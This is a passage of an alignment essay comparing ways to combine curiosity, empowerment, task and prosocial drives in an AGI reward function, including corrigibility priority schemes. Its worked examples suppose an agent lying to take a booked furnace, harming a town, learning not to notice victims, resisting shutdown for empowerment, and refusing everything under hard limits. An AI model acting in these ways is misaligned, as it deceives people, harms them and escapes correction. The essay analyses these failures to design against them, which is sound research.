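Many programmers simply choose a weight for curiosity. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes a weighted sum of curiosity and task reward as a common approach. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds the two without weighting them.

Chen and colleagues use a small map to show how a fixed weight can fail. Every location is new at first, so the agent can collect novelty bonuses by running along a corridor at the bottom, while the task rewards are at the top. The best weight also differs between games and can change during training, since exploration may matter less once the agent has found some reward.

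Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains two policies. One pursues only task reward and the other also pursues curiosity. Ideally, the curious policy would have to earn as much task reward as the best possible task-only policy. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so the algorithm compares the curious policy with the task-only policy it has trained so far. The curious policy tries to maximize

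(1 + α) × task reward + curiosity reward

The algorithm raises α when the curious policy earns less task reward than the other one, and lowers it when the curious policy earns more. Suppose α is 1, the curious policy is 10 points behind, and the algorithm adds a tenth of the gap to α. α rises to 2, and the task then counts three times as much as curiosity instead of twice as much.

EIPO matched the better of the two ordinary methods in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. EIPO resembles a gradual, reversible version of Byrnes's switch, and developers would not have to schedule it. But the algorithm responds only to how curiosity affects the task score, so it might not turn curiosity down before the agent became dangerous.

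Nguyen and Nguyen go further by letting the weight on curiosity vary from one situation to another, because an agent may know one part of its world well and another barely at all. They train a small network to give curiosity more weight in situations where it tends to precede high task reward. In MiniGrid, a set of small puzzle worlds with rare rewards, their agents learned faster and more steadily than agents with a fixed weight. *SuS* (2026) describes a way to learn the weights of two curiosity signals during training, where one signal encourages coherent strategies and the other encourages new ones.

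These methods could make things worse for the town. If huge simulations have usually led to better designs, Nguyen and Nguyen's network would tend to increase the curiosity weight when the agent has a chance to run another. Developers could include wellbeing in the task reward, but a large enough gain in solar-cell design could still outweigh the harm of a cold night. They could also adapt EIPO to require that curiosity not lower the wellbeing score, but the Atari experiments did not test this. The algorithm would also have to let its policies act to find out how much harm they did, which is fine in a video game but not when a real town's heating is at stake.

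### Are curiosity and empowerment nearly enough?

Jacob Cannell thinks that a few general drives explain most human motivation. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), the main one is the drive for empowerment, which is how much an agent could influence the future. Formally, empowerment is the maximum amount of information that the agent's possible actions can put into the future state of the world.

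If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent could bring about. An agent in the middle of a room that could reach 16 places has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. In a dead end where it could reach only two, it has 1 bit. Simulated agents rewarded only for approximate versions of empowerment have learned to use keys, escape predators and run. An early definition measured the agent's control over what it would perceive. It had a flaw much like the noisy TV problem, because an agent could score highly by standing in front of a mirror, where its every movement changes the view.

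Cannell argues that people's desires for knowledge, status and fun all come from empowerment, and that curiosity does too, since an agent has to understand the world before it can control it. His main exceptions are sex and the mechanisms behind empathy and love.

Byrnes disagrees in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. He argues that babies can't work out which actions will give them more options later, so evolution gave them many simpler drives, such as a fear of heights. Even adults often gain power without aiming for it; a vengeful person, for example, may discourage attackers without having thought about deterrence. Cannell replied that babies use a general signal for control to learn to move their limbs and later to influence what their parents believe. In his view, the desire for status grows out of this.

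Their later discussion of play-fighting favors Byrnes. Young animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, and any benefit in adult fights comes too late for trial and error to teach them. Cannell argues that an animal dislikes being pinned because it has few options left. This explains why his cat runs from his dog during the game, but not why either starts it. Cannell has a better case on walking, which simulated bodies can learn from general drives alone. But newborn babies make stepping movements long before they can walk, so people also seem to have more specific help.

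Byrnes and Cannell disagree partly about degree. Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell said this sounded reasonable. Byrnes guesses that Cannell might expect about 5 innate reactions behind human social instincts, while Byrnes himself would expect about 30. They also agree that altruism depends partly on its own circuitry, which a capable agent could lack, so on either view developers would still have to add the drive they want.

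A drive to accept correction might face stronger opposition if Cannell is right that agents become capable through a reward for their own empowerment. A curious agent may resist being switched off because it wants to go on learning. An agent rewarded for empowerment has a more direct reason to resist, because its empowerment falls to zero when it can no longer act. It would want control for its own sake, whereas other agents might seek it only as a means to their goals. A reward for accepting correction would therefore directly oppose the drive that made the agent capable.

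Cannell would therefore reward an AGI for empowering other people. He cites experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which a helper opened a door for another agent without knowing what that agent wanted. The helper also got out of the other agent's way when its planning horizon was long enough, but with a shorter horizon it blocked the other agent's path to stop it from making a poor choice.

Byrnes worries that an AGI designed to maximize people's empowerment would want them to accumulate power and never use it for the things they care about. It might even change their desires so that they wanted this too. Cannell suggested having the AGI maximize people's empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048, so that it would not care how they used their power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid that specific problem.

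But Cannell also says that even an altruistic AGI would probably need some reward for its own empowerment to get started. It would then have a selfish drive alongside the altruistic one, and the balance between them might change. In an earlier discussion, he warned that a brain-inspired AGI could go wrong if its altruistic part became less important later, or if the AGI cared about too few people, for example only its creator, who would eventually die.

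A loss of altruism would be harder to make up for than a loss of curiosity. A capable agent without innate curiosity would still have reasons to seek information, because information helps with almost any goal. An agent that stopped caring about people might have a reason to treat them well only while it needed them.

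## Ways of combining drives into one decision

Suppose the solar-cell agent wants to test a material in a furnace that another research team has booked. Under plan A, it asks the team first and takes whatever time they can spare. Under plan B, it lies to the technician that the team has already agreed. The agent's task drive, curiosity drive and intended prosocial drive score the plans like this:

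| | Task | Curiosity | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (ask first) | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| Plan B (deceive) | 9 | 6 | −1 |

The agent can carry out only one plan, so its code needs a rule, called a scalarization, that combines the three scores into one. If the rule is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for the task and curiosity drives and w for the prosocial drive, plan A totals 6 + w and plan B totals 15 − w. The agent chooses plan A, which involves asking first, only if w is above 4.5.

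A cautious programmer might set w to 6. Later the agent becomes more capable and thinks of a more elaborate lie, which would get it the furnace for months and is worth 30 on the task instead of 9. That lie totals 30 and asking first totals 12, so the agent lies. To prevent this, w would have to exceed 15. The agent dislikes deceiving people as much as before, but if another drive has no upper limit, it can outweigh that dislike at any fixed w.

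Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, proved a version of this for agents that choose partly at random. One of their examples is an assistant that receives a request to share a document. The task stakes, uT, are higher when the request is urgent, and the conduct stakes, uC, are higher when the document is sensitive. The assistant shares it with probability

σ(θT·uT − θC·uC), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

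Here θT and θC are fixed weights, and σ turns any number into a probability, mapping 0 to 50 percent. If θT is positive, the probability of sharing approaches 100 percent as the request becomes more urgent, even for a document that nobody ever wants shared.

They calculated how high the task stakes must be before such an agent breaks a rule, using an invented environment of 144 situations. In the 60 situations with conduct stakes of 2 or more, people never approve of the task action. The best-fitting weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With these weights and conduct stakes of 2.5, the agent breaks the rule more often than not once the task stakes pass 3.4, and about 97 percent of the time when they reach 5. Setting the task weight, θT, to zero would stop urgency from having any effect, but the agent would then do the task at most half the time, even when people nearly always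 wanted it done.

Weighted sums can also rule out good compromises. Suppose that under plan C the agent uses the furnace in a gap between bookings and tells the team straight afterwards. The plan scores 6 for the task, 3 for curiosity and +0.2 on the prosocial drive, a total of 9 + 0.2w. It beats plan A only if w is below 3.75, and plan B only if w is above 5, so no weight makes the agent choose it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general limitation. On a graph of two scores, a plan that lies below the straight line between two others can never have the highest weighted sum.

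### Caps and diminishing returns

Programmers could cap the task score at 5 and the curiosity score at 3. Plan A still totals 6 + w, and each lie now totals 8 − w, so Plan A beats both lies whenever the prosocial weight w is above 1. Plan C totals 8 + 0.2w and wins whenever w is between 0 and 2.5.

AI developers already use caps of this kind. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains AI agents that search for information, giving them up to 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right material. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one. But the bonus can still reverse the ranking when two answers are closer in correctness. An answer worth 0.6 with no bonus scores less than one worth 0.4 with the full bonus, which totals 0.65.

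A cap makes the agent less ambitious. With the task capped at 5, an honestly designed solar cell that deserved a score of 30 would be worth no more to the agent than one that deserved 5. Programmers could raise the caps to 50 and 30, but then a good enough lie could total 80 − w, and w would have to exceed 37.

The period the cap covers also matters. Suppose the caps apply to each day's reward, and a single lie gets the agent the furnace for 100 days. The agent earns 8 points a day instead of 6, or 200 extra points in all, but incurs the prosocial penalty only once. The weight must now exceed 100 to prevent the lie.

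A gentler alternative is to give task and curiosity scores diminishing returns. Programmers could add 1 to each score and take the natural logarithm, so that task scores of 4, 9 and 30 count as about 1.6, 2.3 and 3.4. The prosocial weight then has to exceed about 0.8 to prevent the original lie and 1.3 to prevent the elaborate one. A lie worth a million points would require a weight of about 6.5, compared with 500,000 under the plain sum. The agent still prefers a better solar cell to a worse one, but a valuable enough lie can outscore honesty.

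Byrnes has a similar worry about his safety Thought Assessors for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. He calls adding up their scores a "probably-bad" answer, because a plan could fail catastrophically on every quality but one and make up for it with an astronomical score on that one. He expects he would use strongly diminishing returns, perhaps with a minimum acceptable score for each quality, though he says he has little opinion about the details.

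### Giving the worst score the most influence

Under maximin, the agent chooses the plan whose lowest score from any drive is highest. The lowest score is 1 for plan A and −1 for both lies, so the agent chooses plan A and asks first, however much a lie would help with the task. Maximin doesn't require a weight for the prosocial drive, but the drives' scores must be on comparable scales.

Maximin protects whichever drive scores lowest, which may not be the intended one. If asking first would delay the project so badly that plan A's task score fell to −2, the agent would lie, because −1 is better than −2. Maximin also compares plans only by their lowest scores, so a plan scoring 1.1 on all three drives would beat plan A, despite being much worse for the task.

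Softer versions let the other scores count a little. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth forms of maximin and similar rules, which suit learning algorithms that improve by small adjustments. One soft maximin is an average that weights each score x by e^(−x), so low scores count far more than high ones. With these weights, plan A gets about 1.4 and both lies get about −1. An ordinary average would give plan A 2.3 and the original lie 4.7.

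*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Its most successful function uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses. On three of four test tasks, agents using it learned faster than agents using an earlier threshold-based method.

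A simple function with this shape is ln(1 + x) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses. It turns +1 into 0.7 and −1 into −1.7. If every drive goes through this function and has a weight of 1, plan A totals 3.4, the original lie 2.5 and the elaborate lie 3.7, so the agent refuses the original lie but tells the elaborate one. A larger harm is much harder to outweigh. The function turns a prosocial score of −5 into about −147, and a lie with that score would need a task score more than 60 digits long to beat plan A.

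This makes the agent's behavior very sensitive to the scale programmers use to measure harm. If they recorded the same harm as −0.5 instead of −5, it would count as only −0.6. Under a weighted sum, multiplying the weight by 10 would correct for this, but here no single weight would restore the agent's original reaction to both small and large harms.

### Drives that the agent can satisfy

People usually stop eating when they are full, and an AGI's drives could work the same way. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as progress towards a set of ideal levels, or set points. If h1, h2 and so on are the body's current levels of things like glucose and warmth, and h1\*, h2\* and so on are the set points, the total drive is

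D = (|h1\* − h1|^n + |h2\* − h2|^n + ...)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is D before the action minus D after it. When n > m > 1, the formula reproduces several facts about animals, such as food being more rewarding when they are hungrier.

Suppose the solar-cell agent has set points of 5 for the task, 3 for curiosity and 1 for the prosocial drive, and all three levels start at 0. With n = 4 and m = 2, D starts at √(5⁴ + 3⁴ + 1⁴), or about 26.6. Plan A reduces D to 1.4, for a reward of 25.2. The original lie overshoots the task and curiosity set points and moves the prosocial level in the wrong direction, so D falls only to 18.8 and the reward is 7.8. The elaborate lie overshoots the task set point so far that its reward is about −598.

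Too much heat is as bad for an animal as too little, but an agent shouldn't avoid designing an excellent solar cell, so programmers could penalize only shortfalls. Both lies would then score about 22.6, still less than plan A.

A more serious problem is that an unmet need reduces the reward for meeting the others. Keramati and Gutkin intended this effect because hunger inhibits sexual behavior and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. In the example, closing a prosocial gap of 2 earns 4 points if the agent's other needs are met, but only 0.3 if it is 5 points short on the task. The agent would therefore care least about people when it was furthest behind on its task. Programmers could avoid this by calculating the prosocial reward separately, but they would then need a rule for combining it with the other rewards.

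The agent could also hurt people and make amends later. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent maximizing its discounted rewards also minimizes its discounted distance from the set points. Without discounting, only the starting and final levels matter, because gains and losses along the way cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. An agent that discounts very little has only slightly more reason to avoid temporary harm than one that doesn't discount. If its other needs are met and γ is 0.99, the agent loses 4 points by opening a prosocial gap of 2 and regains 3.96, after discounting, by closing it one step later.

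Even in animals, the reward depends on an estimate of what the body needs. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key when the reward was water they could drink, but not when the water went straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste makes the brain overestimate its nutritional value. Similarly, an agent with a prosocial set point might be rewarded by seeing people smile even if they were not happy.

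### Hard limits

Programmers could instead forbid plans with a prosocial score below 0. The agent would then discard both lies before comparing anything else, however high their task scores were.

Learning algorithms often enforce a limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty written λ. The agent maximizes

task + curiosity + λ × (prosocial score − limit)

The algorithm raises λ when the agent breaks the limit and lowers λ when the agent stays within it. The EIPO method for tuning curiosity adjusts its α in much the same way.

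Suppose the limit is 0, and λ starts at 0, rises by 1 after each lie and falls by 1 each time the agent asks first. The agent lies five times before λ reaches 5, which is above the 4.5 needed to make it ask first. Asking lowers λ to 4, so the agent lies the next time, and it alternates from then on. Its prosocial score averages exactly 0, so it meets the limit on average while lying half the time. If the elaborate lie becomes available, the agent will tell it about 10 times before λ is high enough to stop it.

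A brain-like agent could avoid this by checking every plan separately, since it scores its plans before acting. Its safety would then depend on the accuracy of the estimated prosocial score. A lie that the Thought Assessor wrongly scored at +0.1 would pass the check, and its high task score would make it the agent's first choice.

An agent with hard limits may also have no permitted action left. In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) tested Bartleby, a small model that most of them develop at the company Evercursion. Bartleby chooses between actions that another AI agent proposes, such as commands to run on a server. It estimates how well each action serves several goals, each with a target and a lower "survival floor". If no action meets every target, the model lowers the target for a less important goal one step at a time,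 but never below its floor. If every action falls below at least one floor, it refuses them all.

The solar-cell agent could work similarly. With a task target of 6 and a prosocial floor of 0, it would reject the lies, lower the task target to 4 and ask first.

Bartleby refused all 80 sets of actions in one test where every option was bad. In another test it never approved a bad action, but it chose the safe one in only 71.25 percent of cases and refused everything in the other 28.75 percent. A similar model that could refuse but had no floors wrongly refused in 12.5 percent. Bartleby was also unreliable when testers moved the floors, responding correctly to both versions in only 24 of 48 pairs of cases in one test set, though it got all 30 pairs right in another.

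Byrnes doesn't consider indecision dangerous in an early AGI, unless it is in charge of something like a crashing plane. He worries more about an agent that refuses nearly everything, because its developers would probably reduce its caution gradually until it became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough. A built-in prohibition can also be mistaken. Brennan and colleagues note that an agent can't unlearn one, which is useful if later training rewards only the task, but also prevents experience from correcting the mistake.

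### Strict priority

Another approach, lexicographic ordering, compares plans on the intended drive first and uses the other drives only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. Plan A beats both lies on the prosocial score, so the agent never considers how useful the lies are.

But suppose that asking the team by message instead of in person would score 0.99 on the prosocial drive and 9 on the task. The agent would still choose plan A, giving up 5 task points for 0.01 more on the prosocial drive. Estimated scores are almost never exactly equal, so the task and curiosity scores would rarely affect a decision, while random errors in the prosocial score often would. The agent might keep looking for a slightly kinder way to ask and never get to the furnace.

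Ignoring small differences creates another problem, because a brain-like agent compares thoughts one at a time. Suppose it treats prosocial differences below 0.1 as ties, and keeps thinking of plans that are each 0.09 worse for people than the last but slightly better for the task. Each new plan then beats the one before it. After 23 steps, the agent has gone from a plan with a prosocial score of +1 to one below −1, which it would have rejected if it had compared the two directly.

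Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies strict priority to corrigibility. The proposed assistant has five reward terms, in this order:

1. Deference gives +1 for waiting for a person's approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. Switch access penalizes any change in how likely the off switch is to work.
3. Truthfulness gives +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
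4. Low impact penalizes actions that change how well the assistant could achieve a range of other goals, which is a sign that it has done something hard to reverse.
5. The task term measures ordinary usefulness and always lies between −B and B.

Despite calling this lexicographic, Nayebi adds the terms together with decreasing weights, α1 to α5, and requires sufficiently large gaps between them:

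α1 > α3 + ½α4 + B·α5

α3 > ½α4 + B·α5

α4 > (2B/c)·α5

Here c is the size of the low-impact penalty that has to outweigh any gain on the task. For example, if B is 1 and c is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Finite weights can work only because the task score has a ceiling, so the approach has much in common with caps.

Nayebi's first theorem concerns a game with a single round, in which the assistant can act immediately, wait for approval or shut itself down. If it waits, the person can approve the action or switch the assistant off. Both may have incomplete information about the situation. Nayebi proves that under these weights, an assistant with an optimal policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible. It pursues the task only after meeting those priorities. Such an assistant would ask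 before every action, including using the furnace, which could make it very slow to work with.

This partly answers Max Harms's fear that other goals would weaken corrigibility, because the task term can never outweigh deference. But the proof assumes that the assistant has the right reward terms and plans perfectly with them.

The second theorem allows for errors in planning and reward. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most C × (planning error + 4 × reward error), where C is smaller when the safety margins are larger. The reward error is the largest error in any possible situation. A learned honesty score that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong about one unusual plan, which would make the guarantee very weak.

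A third theorem covers repeated rounds, including cases where the assistant creates further agents with the same reward terms. It requires each safety margin to exceed

2·Bmax·γ/(1 − γ), where Bmax = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B·α5

One of the margins is less than α4, and Bmax is more than 4α4 because the other safety weights are all larger than α4. The inequality can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. An assistant that discounted the next step so heavily could not plan a long research project. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't help, because it also increases Bmax.

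To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi also has to assume that an overseer will switch the assistant off whenever they expect its action to do more harm than good. The proof no longer holds if someone changes the assistant's reward terms. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever behave badly, although people can check its behavior efficiently over a limited number of steps.

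### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton, argues that maximizing reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn to use tools, persuade people to help or found a company to collect more. The reward is a scalar, a single number at each moment, which they said could represent a weighted combination of several objectives. They preferred this general approach to separate methods for problems with several objectives.

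Vamplew and colleagues replied that this sounds like the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. They argued for keeping the objectives separate, as a vector of rewards, which they considered the more general approach because a single reward is just a vector with one entry. They added that the brain may use something like a common currency to compare food with water, but the relative value of the two changes as an animal becomes hungry or thirsty.

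They are right that a weighted sum can't express every reasonable preference, as plan C illustrates. They also say that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. This is true if scores can vary continuously, since however large the prosocial weight, there could be a prosocial difference too small to outweigh a gain on the task. But an agent choosing from a short list can always assign numbers in the right order, such as 1 to plan A and 0 to plan B. Caps, logarithms and maximin also produce a single number.

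Nayebi makes the stronger claim that no single scalar reward can satisfy five standard criteria for corrigibility, such as shutting down on request, across a certain class of environments. In these environments, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can get more than twice the highest genuine reward by tampering, so it is unsurprising that maximizing reward leads to trouble. Nayebi's own assistant also maximizes one number, the weighted sum of its five terms, so its advantage has to come from what those terms reward.

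A brain-like agent would combine both approaches, with many Thought Assessors contributing to a single valence. The practical case for keeping the scores separate until then is fairly strong. If the agent lied about the furnace, its programmers could see whether it had misjudged the harm or given it too little weight. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent can learn about several possible weightings at once and change its behavior quickly when people's priorities change. It could also ask for help when unsure which trade-off people would want. They acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might still deceive its overseers.

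### Separate signals for separate learners

Byrnes also disagrees with Silver and colleagues, but for a different reason. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he argues that a single reward, however well it combines the drives, can't train every part of a brain.

A young songbird has to divide its time between practicing its song and looking for food. Rewarding it for singing well would help it find the right notes, but it needs the most practice when it sings badly. If practicing earns 2 points because the song is still poor and foraging earns 5, the bird will forage and never learn to sing. Rewarding bad singing would make it practice, but would teach it the wrong notes. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve the problem either, because a bird that was improving slowly would have little reason to continue.

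Byrnes says that evolution solved this with two signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, while the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practice when the song is worse.

Perception needs its own training signal too. Byrnes imagines a camper who hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If his whole brain learned to make such unpleasant experiences less likely, he might sensibly avoid camping in the outback, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognizing spiders. The same kind of learning could teach the solar-cell agent not to notice when people are upset.

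Byrnes suggests training the part of an AGI that talks to people separately from the part that designs solar panels. The talking part's reward would depend only on clear and honest communication. Plan B's 9 task points might still lead the planner to favor the furnace, but the talking part would get no reward for lying to the technician. Byrnes has no detailed design, and he warns that the parts might try to trick or hack one another. The most dangerous period would be when the planner was clever enough to undermine the other parts but did not yet agree with how its designers had built it.

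*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a design by Dulberg and colleagues in which independent sub-agents each learn to satisfy one bodily need and compete to choose the next action. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues report that this design helps agents explore and adapt in complex, changing environments. They also suggest that it may explain why people so often describe themselves as having several selves.

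Learning each need separately would not by itself protect an intended drive. If the solar-cell agent added up the scores from a separate sub-agent for each drive, it would still lie at any prosocial weight below 4.5. If the sub-agent with the most at stake decided, the task sub-agent would choose the lie, because it would gain 5 points while the prosocial sub-agent would lose only 2. If each sub-agent had one vote, the task and curiosity sub-agents would outvote the prosocial one two to one.

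## When the prosocial signal switches on and off

Every rule for combining drives needs a prosocial score, and in people that score changes with the situation. A friend's toothache bothers us more than a stranger's, and a stranger's hardly bothers us when we are running for a train. Context gating means switching or scaling a drive according to the situation or the agent's internal state.

The effective strength of a gated drive is its weight multiplied by its gate, g, which runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The solar-cell agent's reward then becomes

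r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + g·w3·r3

The overnight simulations scored 6 for learning, 5 for the task and −4 for wellbeing, while waiting until morning totaled 5. If w3 is 2, the simulations total 11 − 8g, so the agent waits only if g is above 0.75. Raising w3 to 100 lowers that threshold to 0.015. But when the gate is closed (g = 0), the simulations total 11 at any weight, so the agent runs them and the town goes cold.

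Stricter rules don't help when the gate is closed, because the lie about the furnace then has a prosocial score of 0 instead of −1. The lie passes a hard limit that forbids scores below 0. Under strict priority, lying and asking first tie at 0, so the agent chooses by task score and lies. Neither rule distinguishes a plan that harms nobody from one whose victims the agent isn't thinking about.

### The gates in human sympathy

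In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes several conditions that must be met before one person's suffering evokes another's sympathy. First, crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and touch by turning on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species). Learned predictors can also turn it on when a person is only thinking of someone absent. The sympathy circuit does nothing while the signal is off.

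Once the prosocial signal is on, the brain still has to work out what the other person feels. Suppose you see that your boss, Zoe, looks strained. Byrnes thinks your attention leaves your own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second, and the part of your cortex that models feelings then settles on stress, which fits Zoe. A predictor that learned to recognize stress from your own experience now responds to hers. It learns only while you are attending to your own body, because otherwise it would soon learn that Zoe's stress doesn't predict yours. A separate predictor may have learned that conversations with Zoe are stressful for you, so the brain can tell her feelings from your own.

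How Zoe's stress affects you depends on the friend-or-enemy setting. Her stress is unpleasant to you if you see her as a friend and pleasant if you see her as an enemy. At the extreme, the enemy setting produces an urge to attack. Byrnes thinks other instincts mostly determine the setting, but he suggests that you drift towards seeing someone as a friend if good things happen around them, as when they feed you when you're hungry. An AGI that copied this rule might come to like whoever supplied it with computers and dislike the engineer who kept halting its simulations to check them. The people responsible for correcting the agent would then be the most likely to lose its sympathy.

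The reaction is stronger when arousal, a momentary jump in alertness, is higher. You may feel warmly towards both your neighbor and your boss, but you react more strongly to your boss's feelings because more depends on them. Byrnes used to think that we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks the desire depends on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about admiration from a four-year-old who idolized him.

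In a simplified version, the gate is a product:

g = p × f × a

Here p is 1 if the agent is thinking of the other as a person and 0 if it isn't, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and a is the arousal the person evokes. If the agent's supervisor evokes an arousal of 1 and the townspeople evoke 0.1, the same harm counts ten times as much when it happens to the supervisor. The agent would then leave the town its heating only if the wellbeing weight exceeded 15, instead of 1.5. Byrnes doubts that arousal acts only as a multiplier, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

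He is confident about the detectors and the learned predictors, but calls the circuit he builds from them speculative and oversimplified. The circuit is therefore a guide to what programmers might build, but not yet a description of the brain.

The gates also influence which social motive develops, because Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from the same circuit. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably when somebody makes eye contact or speaks to her. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration more than other people's happiness. Similarly, an agent whose gate opened mainly when engineers talked to it might work hard to please them and care little about people who had never spoken to it.

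### Mistakes about who counts

An agent's moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare it cares about. *Social drives 1* lists five ways human sympathy can miss someone who ought to be in that circle. All five have plausible analogues in the solar-cell agent.

| How sympathy misses someone | What it might look like in the solar-cell agent |
|---|---|
| Not thinking about the person | The agent plans in megawatts and never thinks of the town |
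| Thinking of them, but not as a person | It represents the residents as a demand curve |
| Seeing them as an enemy | The residents have campaigned against the laboratory |
| Seeing them as unimportant | The residents have no influence on the project |
| Believing they are fine | It assumes that every house has a wood stove |

The opposite mistake is to sympathize with things that have no welfare. Byrnes gives a silly example, working to make teddy bears happy, and a real one, the engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, a Google language model. People disagree about many cases in between. Somebody may treat bees as little machines, then start caring about them after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends care. Only the easy cases, such as family members and bacteria, therefore depend on the innate detectors alone, and the rest depend on experience and motives. An AGI with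 the same detectors as ours but a different upbringing could end up caring about different beings.

A prosocial signal that responds to objects could do as much harm in a capable agent as one that misses people, though the danger is less obvious. *Social drives 1* treats the harm mainly as wasted effort, such as spending resources on teddy bears instead of people. The problem is worse if the reward function adds up everyone's wellbeing. If the agent's detectors accept animated characters as people, and each cheerful character adds 0.01 points, the agent can offset the cold town's −4 by animating 400 of them.

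### Learning not to look

Because sympathy makes suffering unpleasant to think about, an agent with a working prosocial drive could learn to keep its prosocial signal switched off in a way that is hard to spot.

In the overnight plan example with w3 at 2, if the agent pictures the cold town with the gate fully open, the plan scores 3 and waiting scores 5, so it waits. If it thinks only about the simulations, the plan scores 11. That thought has the higher valence, so the agent tends to keep it. Curiosity and the task drive have closed the gate just by making the simulations pleasant to think about, though neither drive is directed against people. As a result, the agent doesn't weigh the prosocial drive against them.

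An agent that already associates such plans with suffering may hesitate even without picturing the town. But if it goes ahead and avoids thinking about the residents the next morning, it doesn't get the negative reward that would have corrected its mistake. Its value function instead learns that the plan went well, and the hesitation weakens.

Raising the weight might make this worse. At a weight of 2, the agent loses 8 points when it pictures the town, and at a weight of 10 it loses 40. The larger weight would certainly stop the plan if the agent had to picture the town, but it also gives the agent five times as much to gain from not picturing it. Developers who increased w3 because they saw the agent neglecting people could end up with an agent that was better at not noticing those people.

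Looking away is the simplest method. Byrnes thinks people also talk themselves into believing that a sufferer is an enemy, is less than a person, doesn't matter or is doing fine. Each mistake in the table can therefore be an accident or a learned habit. A learned habit would probably be harder to remove, since the agent would have a motive to find another excuse.

In people, the pleasure of seeing oneself as compassionate helps keep the prosocial signal on. Byrnes suggests that anxiety does too, because it involuntarily draws attention back to a problem. He also mentions love and an innate drive to think about other people and spend time with them. Programmers who gave an AGI only Sympathy Reward would leave out most of what makes it work in people.

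Adding Approval Reward might not be enough either. People blame anyone who gets involved with a problem and doesn't completely solve it, even if the involvement helped, while they ignore those who stayed away. A blogger called Jai named this pattern the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics. Byrnes explains it by how we learn to recognize compassionate people. We watch how somebody behaves around a person who is suffering, and we learn nothing from somebody who didn't know about the suffering. If he is right, a wish for approval gives the agent a reason to help once others have seen it notice the cold town, but also a reason to avoid finding out that the town is cold.

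### Hungry mice and rats with levers

Two experiments on rodents show how much an animal's care for others can depend on its state and on what that care requires of it. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) studied virgin female mice that had never met pups, which normally ignore pups or look after them. They put two pups aged one to three days in each female's home cage for 15 minutes, and repeated the test after she had gone six hours without food. About 60 percent of the hungry females attacked the pups. Other kinds of stress didn't have this effect, and hunger didn't make the females more likely to attack adult mice or prey.

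The females that attacked were no hungrier than the ones that didn't, so Cao and colleagues looked for a second cause and found it in the reproductive cycle. Among 126 hungry females, 70 percent attacked at the stage called metestrus and only 32 percent at estrus, and the rate followed the ratio of the hormones progesterone and estradiol. When the researchers removed estradiol receptors from the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus that is central to parenting, every female attacked once she was hungry, compared with a predicted 40 percent. Well-fed females still didn't attack after the receptors were removed, so hormones alone were not enough.

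Hunger and hormones act on the same ion channels, which keep neurons in this area active. The hormones affect the number of channels, and hunger neurons elsewhere in the hypothalamus release a substance that inhibits the channels. After 30 minutes of stimulation to the connection from the hunger neurons, all the well-fed mice in that test attacked, but 15 minutes had no effect. Blocking the channels with a drug also made well-fed mice attack, without changing how much they ate.

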